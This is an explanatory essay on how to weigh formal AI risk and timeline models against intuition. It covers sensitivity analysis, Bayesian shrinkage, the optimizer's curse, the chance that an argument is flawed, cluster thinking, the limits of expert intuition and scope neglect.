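# When a Formal AI Risk Model Contradicts Intuition, Which Should Give Way

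## What formal AI risk models are and how they clash with intuition

A formal AI risk model is a set of stated assumptions and rules used to calculate a number, or a spread of numbers, about the dangers of AI. The number may be the year in which AI systems can replace human programmers, the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe, or how many lives a million dollars of prevention would save. Intuition is a judgement reached without a stated calculation. The two often disagree, sometimes for the same person.

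The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how soon AI will take over programming and then AI research itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build it, noticed "a clash" between its output and his intuition, as the model gave later dates than he expected. He decided that his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly followed the model. His colleague Eli Lifland used the same equations but adjusted the model's dates by judgement.

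### The parts of a model

A parameter is a number the modeller puts into the model. The structure is the set of equations and causal links that turn the parameters into a result, which is the output. In a compound-interest calculation, the interest rate is a parameter, the rule that interest earns interest is structure, and the final balance is the output.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimation error in a model's parameters, which comes from having too little data, from approximation error in its structure, which comes from equations that do not match the world. More data reduces estimation error but not approximation error. The paper's example is a model that treats phishing attacks as independent, each with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model understates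 the chance of an eventual break-in, however many attacks the modeller has counted.

Another example of structure comes from the time horizon, a common measure of AI ability. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks, fits a curve that relates an AI's success rate to those times, and finds where the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. In fitting the curve, METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty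 barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Anyone who extends the trend in a straight line is therefore making an assumption about how difficulty rises with task length, even if they don't realise it.

The measurements are also noisy. METR warned in 2026 that its task suite gives unreliable figures above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

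The models also contain a good deal of intuition. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". When the model's output contradicts someone's intuition, their judgement about the result conflicts with several judgements about the inputs, which the equations combine.

Most models return a probability distribution over many possible values rather than a single figure. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any AI would have by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports her median as 24 hours, meaning she thought the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. She saw a one in five chance of a figure below about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and a one in five chance of a figure above about 40 hours (her 80th percentile).

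Modellers usually get such distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a range, and a computer draws a value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that end before 2035 is the model's probability for "before 2035". Sensitivity analysis is simpler. Modellers change one or more assumptions at a time and see which ones affect the result. Kokotajlo did this when he replaced the accelerating time-horizon trend in his model with a steady exponential one and changed nothing else, which delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

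### The main kinds

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability by extending a trend until it crosses a threshold that the modeller considers sufficient. In 1988, Hans Moravec extended the trend in computer speed to the human brain's operations per second and got 2010. The 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain and got about 2050.

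Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff models calculate its length from a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so produces better AI, while new ideas get harder to find. The result depends heavily on how long each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, unless some limit intervenes. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the tenth doubling alone takes more than five years. In the AI Futures Project's median case, with better choice of experiments as the only driver, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the project's simulated runs, the doublings get faster.

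Models of the probability of catastrophe split the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those probabilities. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that starts with the release of an AI that writes convincing phishing messages. In the next steps, someone adapts it for attacks, existing defences miss the new method, and the attackers reach critical infrastructure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the probability is only part of the risk.

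Expected-value calculations multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. A cost-effectiveness estimate then divides the expected good by the money spent. If an event would kill eight billion people and spending $10 million lowers its probability by one in a million, the expected saving is 8,000 lives, at $1,250 each.

### A toy example

Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Suppose a dangerous capability needs a million times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Six tenfold steps make a million, so the capability arrives in 6 years. At fourfold growth it takes about 10 years. In general the wait in years is log R / log g, where R is the required multiple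 and g is the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth | Thousandfold requirement | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 4x | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 2x | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 1.58x | 15 years | 30 years | 45 years |

This table is a small sensitivity analysis, and it shows that the requirement matters little when growth is fast. If growth is tenfold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the result by three years, far less than many people would expect.

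A simulation of the same model might draw the requirement at random from between ten thousand and a hundred million, and the growth rate from between fourfold and tenfold, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The median wait is then 7.5 years. The wait is shorter than 5.3 years in one run in ten, longer than 10.3 years in another one in ten, and never longer than 13.3 years.

A reader whose gut feeling is thirty years therefore disagrees with every run. To keep that estimate, the reader has to reject at least one of the model's assumptions. Growth would have to be a factor of about 1.58 a year, or, if growth is tenfold, the requirement would have to be 10 to the power of 30. The structure could also be wrong. Growth might stay tenfold for three years until money and chips run short, then drop to 29% a year, which also gives thirty years. Or effective compute may be the wrong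 quantity altogether. The AI Futures Project itself wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability looks increasingly doubtful. A reader who finds none of these alternatives plausible has to give up the thirty-year estimate.

### Why logic does not settle the matter

A stands for the toy model's assumptions taken together, and B for arrival within ten years. The arithmetic shows that if A is true, B is true. One reader accepts A and concludes B (modus ponens), while another is confident that B is false and concludes that something in A is false (modus tollens). Both arguments are valid. Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, observes that the two sides share the premise "if A then B" and differ only over what to add to it, so logical form alone can't settle which side is right.

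Williamson shows that replacing outright beliefs with probabilities does not remove the conflict, as the toy model illustrates. The model needs three assumptions: the capability arrives once effective compute is high enough, the required increase is at most a millionfold, and growth is at least fourfold a year. A reader who puts 90% on each must put at least 70% on all three together, however they are related, and so at least 70% on arrival within ten years. If the same reader's gut feeling about arrival within ten years is 5%, these probabilities are inconsistent. The reader can make them consistent either by raising the 5% to at least 70% or by lowering confidence in the assumptions until the doubts about them add up to at least 95%.

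Philosophers call the second move the Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had a hand than he was of any premise in a sceptic's proof that he could not know it. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* points out that a proof cannot make its conclusion more certain than its premises were. It also warns that the move can license fanaticism, since anyone can use it to protect any belief. From Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the essay borrows a distinction between countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, and invalidating it, which means finding the step that fails. "It just can't be that soon" counters the toy model without invalidating it, since nobody yet knows what is wrong with the calculation, if anything is.

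This standoff is rare in mathematics because the premises are proved too, but nobody has proved that effective compute will grow tenfold a year. According to Williamson, the parties need support that everyone in the dispute can inspect and that favours one side. He doubts that an appeal to intuition can provide it, because intuitions are personal and others can reasonably deny them.

### Three things called intuition

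That doubt does not apply equally to every kind of intuition. One kind is an expert's trained judgement of facts, which other people can check against events, as they can check a model. Kokotajlo still gave some weight to his gut feeling because, he said, it had worked fairly well over the years. He cited his earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he had made almost entirely by intuition.

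Some intuitions are only a sense of absurdity, as when someone hears that machines may outthink all of humanity within a decade and dismisses the claim as ridiculous without giving a reason. The reaction may reflect something real, such as the poor record of grand predictions, or only the claim's unfamiliarity. People also differ a good deal in what they find absurd.

Other intuitions are moral judgements about what to do. Someone may accept every figure in the $1,250-a-life calculation and still refuse to take money from a hospital to pay for the programme. No forecast could prove that person wrong, because the objection is not about what will happen. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives the example of a person who would pay $3 to clean one nearby bird after an oil spill. To be consistent, it seems the person should "shut up and multiply" and pay far more to clean thousands of birds. But if they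 would pay nothing for thousands of faraway birds, they could just as consistently "shut up and divide" and pay nothing for the nearby one.

### Alarming and reassuring outputs

A formal model can be either more alarming than intuition or less. Epoch AI, a research group, compared forecasts from around 2022 for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning roughly AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Its weighted average of explicit models gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2050 and a median date of 2089, while the average of forecasts made by judgement gave 57% and 2045. The definitions varied and the weights were subjective, but the gap is wide, and here the models were less alarming than judgement.

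In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project felt that his model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Replacing or adjusting a model's output by judgement is called an override, and the result is the forecaster's all-things-considered view. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of the model had given a probability of under 4% to the acceleration of AI research that they now inferred. Someone who questions only alarming outputs would have had no reason to question that figure, because it was low.

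### Two positions

Some people hold that intuition is how errors in models are found. A model contains only what its builders thought to include, while someone who knows the field also knows much that the model leaves out, so their discomfort with an output may be the earliest sign of a bug or a missing cause. Lifland cites unknown limitations and mistakes in the model as a main reason for moving its dates.

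Others hold that models expose errors in intuition. Few people can intuitively grasp the difference between a factor of a thousand and a factor of a million, or work out compound growth in their heads, and a calculation would be a waste of effort if it could never overturn a prior opinion. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. According to an entry on explicit reasoning on the forum LessWrong, written-out reasoning also lets other people find and correct a bad step, which they can't do with a hunch.

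## Statistical arguments for discounting a surprising result

Someone who can't find the error in a calculation may still have good reason to discount its result. Rough estimates are often far off, and the ones that attract attention are more likely to be too extreme than too moderate. Several writers have used these two facts to argue about how much we should trust a surprising estimate. Their arguments don't always lower the estimated risk, and one of them can raise it from one in a billion to one in a million.

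### Combining an estimate with a prior

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to how some donors used cost-effectiveness estimates. They multiplied several rough guesses, admitted that the product was unreliable, and acted on it anyway because it seemed as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* that an estimate is only one piece of evidence. Donors already have some idea of how much good donations usually do (the prior), and they should combine it with the new estimate to reach a final view (the posterior).

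A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for this by adding the equivalent of ten reviews at the site's mean score of 3.66 to each beer. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves both scores towards the average, and it moves the score based on fewer reviews further.

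Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a general formula. It assumes that the prior and the estimate's error both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation e, then:

posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The prior and the estimate each get a weight proportional to one over their squared standard deviation, so doubling the estimate's standard deviation cuts its weight relative to the prior to a quarter.

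Estimates of how much good a project does can differ by factors of a thousand, so it makes sense to apply the formula to powers of ten. Suppose a donor compares projects with a benchmark, such as a well-tested health charity. The donor's prior is centred on 1 times the benchmark, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, which puts about two-thirds of projects between a tenth of the benchmark and ten times it. An AI risk model then gives an estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark for one project. In powers of ten, the prior's mean is 0 and the estimate is 3. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of one power of ten, the posterior mean is halfway, at 1.5, or about 32 times the benchmark. If the error's standard deviation is three powers of ten, the estimate gets a ninth of the prior's weight, and the posterior mean is 0.3, or about 2 times the benchmark.

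| Error of the estimate | Share of weight on the estimate | Posterior median | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 powers of ten | 80% | 251x | 427x |
| 1 | 50% | 32x | 119x |
| 2 | 20% | 4x | 33x |
| 3 | 10% | 2x | 22x |

The last two columns differ because the average of the powers of ten gives the median of the actual values, not their mean. A small chance of an enormous value pulls the mean up. Even before the donor sees any estimate, the prior has a median of 1 and an expected value of about 14 times the benchmark. In the bottom row, the claimed value is 1,000 and the median is only 2, but the expected value is still 22, and a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation should use the 22. This distinction is easy to miss. GiveWell published a derivation for this kind of distribution that gives the mean of the measurement error as one, but under the derivation's own definitions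 the median is one and the mean is higher.

The same formula applies to the toy model of AI arrival, whose median wait was 7.5 years, and the reader whose gut feeling was 30. The model's figure is the gut feeling halved twice. If each is typically off by a factor of two, the combined answer is the gut feeling halved once, or 15 years. If the model is typically off by a factor of four, the answer is about 23 years. A reader who instead took the model's error from the spread of its simulation runs would get about 9 years, but that spread reflects only the uncertain parameters and leaves out the chance that the structure is wrong. The answer therefore depends mostly on e, which the reader has to judge from outside the model.

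### Doubts about the prior

The prior is also a judgement, as Karnofsky openly acknowledged. He thought his brain drew on many kinds of past experience, and that writing down only the parts he could name and justify would make his prior less accurate. He admitted that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want. He also trusted his intuitions more than the formula, which he used to explain a judgement he had already made. If the formula had turned out to be wrong, he would probably have kept objecting to literal expected values.

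A former GiveWell analyst argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that anyone who can draw their prior can do the Bayesian calculation, however poorly justified the prior is. So if Karnofsky says that an explicit calculation is rarely reasonable, perhaps his intuitions are not priors. The analyst thinks Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound like a settled mathematical method. That objection to the label seems right, but some adjustment is still needed. A donor who ignores the prior is in effect treating every value as equally likely in advance, which few people believe about charities or technology.

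The strength of the prior matters as much as where it is centred. When BeerAdvocate weakened its prior, its rankings changed dramatically, and lesser-known beers overtook famous ones. Readers also risk counting the prior twice when they discount a model's estimate, because modellers often reject inputs that seem too wild and so may have already built in some of the same scepticism.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI threatens human survival, made a different objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. In one of Karnofsky's charts, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10 with an error of 1. The formula gives 5. But if the prior and the error were both right, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Something in the set-up must be wrong, and Yudkowsky thought it better to admit confusion than to compute a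 compromise. Other commenters took the charts as deliberately artificial illustrations, but his check is still useful. If the thousandfold estimate above has an error of one power of ten, a result at least that high should turn up about once in 60 tries, which is reason enough to recheck the prior and the error. If the error is three powers of ten, it should turn up about once in six, and there is no real conflict to explain.

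The shape of the prior can also affect how much an estimate shrinks. Under the normal prior above, about one project in 740 beats the benchmark by a factor of 1,000 or more. A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are much heavier, so extreme values are far more common. If it is fitted to give the same range as the normal curve for the middle half of projects, it puts one project in 14 above that factor. An estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark, with an error of one power of ten, then shrinks to about 130 times, compared with 32 under the normal prior. In Karnofsky's extreme chart, the heavier tails would give a posterior of about 9.8, where the normal prior gives 5.

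Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, argue that people often know a good deal about a prior's centre and spread but very little about its tails, which are crucial when the prior and the data conflict. They say that light-tailed priors may deserve to be called "dogmatic". O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that, with suitable tails, one of two conflicting sources of information loses all its influence as the conflict grows. Roughly, this is the source with the heavier tails. They caution that the proofs do not yet cover models as complex as those in everyday use.

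That rule doesn't automatically favour the model over the intuition. A wrong equation can throw a result off by almost any amount, so the errors of speculative models probably have heavy tails too. When an estimate is very noisy, the prior's tails hardly matter. With an error of three powers of ten, for example, the Cauchy prior also gives a median of just under 2 times the benchmark. The choice of tails matters most for fairly precise estimates, which are the ones worth taking seriously.

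### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage applies to a single estimate. Picking the highest of several estimates creates a further problem, because it selects for upward error even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two projects would each save 100 lives, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to come out at 50 or 150. The higher of the two estimates is 150 three times out of four, so it averages 125, and a donor who relies on it will overestimate the lives saved by 25 on average. With five such projects, the highest estimate averages 147.

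Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and suggested it may be one reason decision-makers distrust the analyses they receive. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, compares it to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. He also stresses that the curse need not lead to bad choices. In the example above, the donor overestimates the result but could not have chosen better.

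But the choices do get worse if some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a charity evaluator with 30 options, whose true effects averaged zero lives saved per million dollars with a standard deviation of 100. When all the estimates had an error of 50, the highest was typically about 50 lives too high, but it belonged to the best charity slightly more than half the time. titotal then made half the options speculative by raising their error to 200, without changing the distribution of true effects. A speculative option now ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative options and funding the highest-ranked of the rest saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the top-ranked option overall.

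Smith and Winkler's remedy is again the shrinkage formula, which gives each estimate a weight of 1/(1 + (spread of errors/spread of true effects)²). The weight is 0.8 for the well-grounded options and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative option has to score four times as high to count as equal. With this correction, titotal's evaluator chose a grounded option 90% of the time and was right about 75% of the time. The penalty depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so speculative projects would deserve no extra discount if their true effects also varied four times as much as those of grounded projects.

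This kind of selection can happen in many ways in AI risk. A foundation may compare dozens of projects and fund the one with the highest estimated benefit. A reader may come across one timeline model out of many because its date was the most startling. The estimate the reader sees has then been selected for being extreme, even if its builders were careful and chose nothing for effect. Selection can also favour reassuring numbers, for instance if a company commissions several risk assessments and publishes the lowest. It is hard to tell how large the correction should be without knowing how many other estimates there were.

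The correction also needs a model of the errors, and titotal lists the difficulties in building one. Nobody observes the true effect of most interventions, so nobody can separate the spread of true effects from the spread of errors. Estimates that share assumptions also share mistakes, which weakens the curse, so a correction that treats the errors as independent is too large. The correction also depends on the shapes of both distributions. If analysts have already examined the leading options more closely, they may have removed part of the error. The former GiveWell analyst concludes that the remedy works for organisations with long records of predicted and actual results, and that donors choosing among new causes hardly ever have such records. People comparing ways to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened are in the same position as those donors.

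GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of these difficulties, but it does discount results that look fragile. For example, it multiplies by 0.13 the measured benefit of deworming, which rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal is not fully convinced that such case-by-case discounts adjust for GiveWell's selection among charities.

Someone who ranks projects by gut feeling is also picking the highest of several noisy estimates, and titotal expects those estimates to be noisier than calculated ones. These arguments are therefore not a reason to replace the calculations with gut feeling.

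### When the argument itself may be flawed

Shrinkage pulls a result towards what one expected, and people often take this to mean that doubt about an alarming model makes the danger smaller. For very low probabilities, doubt has the opposite effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

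P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still puts the risk at only one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the reader's overall estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

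One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite hospital studies that found dose errors in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected their own paper because a simulation error had produced wrong figures for expected disappointment, though the pattern they had described still held.

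A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the probability of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10 to the power of −40 for a black-hole disaster at a later collider. A figure that small has almost no effect on the overall probability of disaster, because any realistic chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger.

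Doubt about an argument should raise a very low risk estimate, because a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. In the middle of the range, a mistake could just as well have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues note that doubt should lower estimates close to certainty. They also note that a second, independent argument reduces the extra risk from doubt, since both arguments would have to fail. This is their answer to the objection that no argument is perfectly safe, so the extra risk would never go away. They apply the method to their own paper too. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported risks at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still becomes about one in ten million.

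Ord and colleagues concede that P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, is usually the hardest number to estimate. In the worked example, it matters as much as the chance of a flaw. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe would not change. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, so anyone whose argument fails is left with what they believed without it, which is again a prior. For example, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the safety argument. People could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. After repairing the gap, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

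Published estimates of AI catastrophe are rarely close to one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets aside comparisons with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about tiny chances of enormous harm, because these estimates are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in the argument hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. But that assumes a flaw is unlikely, and AI models are much less well established than collider physics.

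Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. A reader of an AI forecast might be 95% sure that the theory is adequate, for instance that ability depends on effective compute. The same reader might give the model's equations an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the code a 95% chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives a 72% chance that all three are sound, and so a 28% chance of a flaw somewhere. If the reader would put the event at 30% without the forecast, then a forecast of 4% becomes about 11%, and a forecast of 95% becomes about 77%. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave a probability under 4% to an acceleration that the project later inferred. With these numbers, which are only illustrative, a probability like that would nearly triple.

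### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

All the methods so far end in one calculation, and a large enough number can still dominate it. Karnofsky described an alternative, cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of a single model and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighing their conclusions by how reliable each perspective is.

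His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then discounts the results. She halves the vaccination estimate twice, once for weak evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. She cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, then by 80% because experts prefer the other charity, and then by another 95% because charities of its kind have a worse record. Even after these discounts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easily possible when the estimate counts all the people who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker treats the space calculation as one weak point in that charity's favour and chooses vaccination, because the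 more reliable considerations support it.

Cluster thinking caps the influence of any single model. It gives no more weight to a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another than to an equally shaky argument that the first is 10 times as promising.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to derive this behaviour formally, while warning that his framework might be badly flawed. He treats each perspective as a model with its own estimate and uncertainty. In the simplest version, each model's weight is one over its squared uncertainty, as in the shrinkage formula. These weights produce a cap only if the uncertainty grows with the claim. If the uncertainty stays fixed, a claim of 100,000 times moves the average five times as far, in powers of ten, as a claim of 10 times. With the earlier prior centred on the benchmark, a claim of 10 times with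 an error of one power of ten gives a median of 3.2 times, while a claim of 100,000 times with an error of five powers of ten gives only 1.6. It is often reasonable to assume that wilder claims are less reliable, but this isn't always true, since astronomers can measure the enormous distance to a star well.

Karnofsky defends cluster thinking partly on its results, arguing that a single missing factor can ruin a long chain of reasoning and that good forecasters usually combine several views. He adds that if one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely cause would be a coding error. These arguments support combining models more strongly than they support capping the influence of any one model, and they assume that the models are reasonably independent. Two timeline models that both extend METR's time-horizon trend share any error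 in that trend. Likewise, expert opinion, convention and a reader's own unease may all come from the same feeling that a claim is strange, so counting them as three perspectives would count that feeling three times.

Karnofsky says cluster thinking helps people choose actions without settling how likely space colonisation is or how much it would be worth. It is therefore of limited help to a forecaster who has to give a date or a probability. Cluster thinking also favours what seems normal, so people who use it will tend to underrate a strange claim that is true. Karnofsky considers sequence thinking better for finding new and important ideas, because it makes assumptions explicit and lets extreme factors carry extreme weight, and he suspects that the world has too little of it.

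Cluster thinkers may find no fault in an argument and still give it little weight, which can frustrate people arguing with them. Karnofsky advises anyone who wants to change such a person's mind to reduce the uncertainty behind the argument, not just show that it has no visible mistakes. The builder of an AI risk model could do this by testing the model's weakest inputs against new data, or by reaching the same result with a method that doesn't depend on those inputs.

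## Arguments that intuition is the part to revise

Shrinkage moves a surprising estimate towards a prior, which for AI catastrophe is mostly intuition. If that intuition is poor, shrinkage moves the estimate towards a mistake. There are several reasons to think it is poor, and the first concerns how people develop good intuitions.

### When experts can trust their intuition

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were responding to. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

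*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. In their view, skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation brings to mind what a person has learned from similar ones. This requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

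A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their odds. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political events as close to unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock's research, which found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century physician often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and he tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

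Intuition about AI catastrophe meets neither condition. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, so nobody has learned which signs come before it. Short-run research judgement partly meets both. A researcher who guesses whether a training method will work may find out within days or weeks and can make hundreds of these guesses, but the field changes so quickly that old cues may stop working.

The same person can therefore have good intuitions about the next AI system and poor ones about the next thirty years. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Kahneman sees it as one source of overconfidence, because success at short-term judgements makes people confident about long-term ones, where feedback is rare and ambiguous. Feeling certain is also weak evidence of being right. When Kahneman assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, he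 felt sure he could tell how each would perform, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

These conditions are a problem for models of catastrophe too. According to Kahneman and Klein, a good algorithm needs the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Formulas often do better than experts in noisy settings, largely because they are consistent. But their designers usually had many past cases to fit them to, and there are no past AI catastrophes. The argument is therefore a reason to trust intuition less, but not to trust the model more.

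### Scope neglect

Intuition also responds weakly to quantity. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked visitors at two shopping malls how much they would pay to protect migratory birds from ponds of waste oil. They told three groups, each of just under 300 people, that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds a year respectively.

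| Birds saved | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds increased a hundredfold, the mean offer rose by a tenth and the median didn't change. One common explanation for this scope neglect is that people imagine a single bird covered in oil and offer an amount that matches how they feel about it.

Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it expected surveys like this to help determine the damages it owed. According to one of the researchers, Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the team ran the studies. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, raises a more serious problem, which is that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone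 who paid attention to the percentages saw three small numbers. When Carson trimmed the extreme answers, offers rose with the share of birds saved, by about $8.50 per percentage point. He counts more than 30 tests that put different versions of a question to separate groups, and argues that careful survey design can usually avoid insensitivity to scope.

Even some of Carson's evidence shows a weak response to scale. In another Exxon-funded survey, people offered an average of about $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, although the single area made up about a tenth of the land. Carson rightly treats this as proof that people notice scale. Economic theory does not require them to pay ten times as much for ten times the land, since each additional area may matter less to them. But the same pattern would be hard to defend for human lives, because the last thousand people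 saved matter as much as the first.

Scope neglect is therefore a good reason to distrust gut feeling about how much prevention is worth. Someone who feels about equally alarmed by a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills eight billion can't use that feeling to check a cost-effectiveness estimate. But the experiment measured what people would pay. It doesn't show that people who neglect scope also misjudge probabilities, and they may still be right that a catastrophe is unlikely.

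### The sense of absurdity

Many people dismiss the possibility of AI catastrophe because it sounds absurd. Yudkowsky argues that this reaction usually reflects how little a claim resembles what people already know. Rejecting unfamiliar claims is often a good rule of thumb. For example, people who expect objects to fall are usually right. But a helium balloon rises, and anyone who can calculate its lift should trust the calculation over the feeling that things fall.

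*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the three situations in which Yudkowsky thinks the rule fails. In the first, as with the balloon, people know the underlying laws. In the second, they have abstract evidence, such as a set of studies, but ignore it because the conclusion sounds wrong. In the third, the familiar pattern doesn't last, which Yudkowsky thinks is normal over fifty years. In 1913, US prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had told investors that people would speak across the Atlantic by radio before many years had passed.

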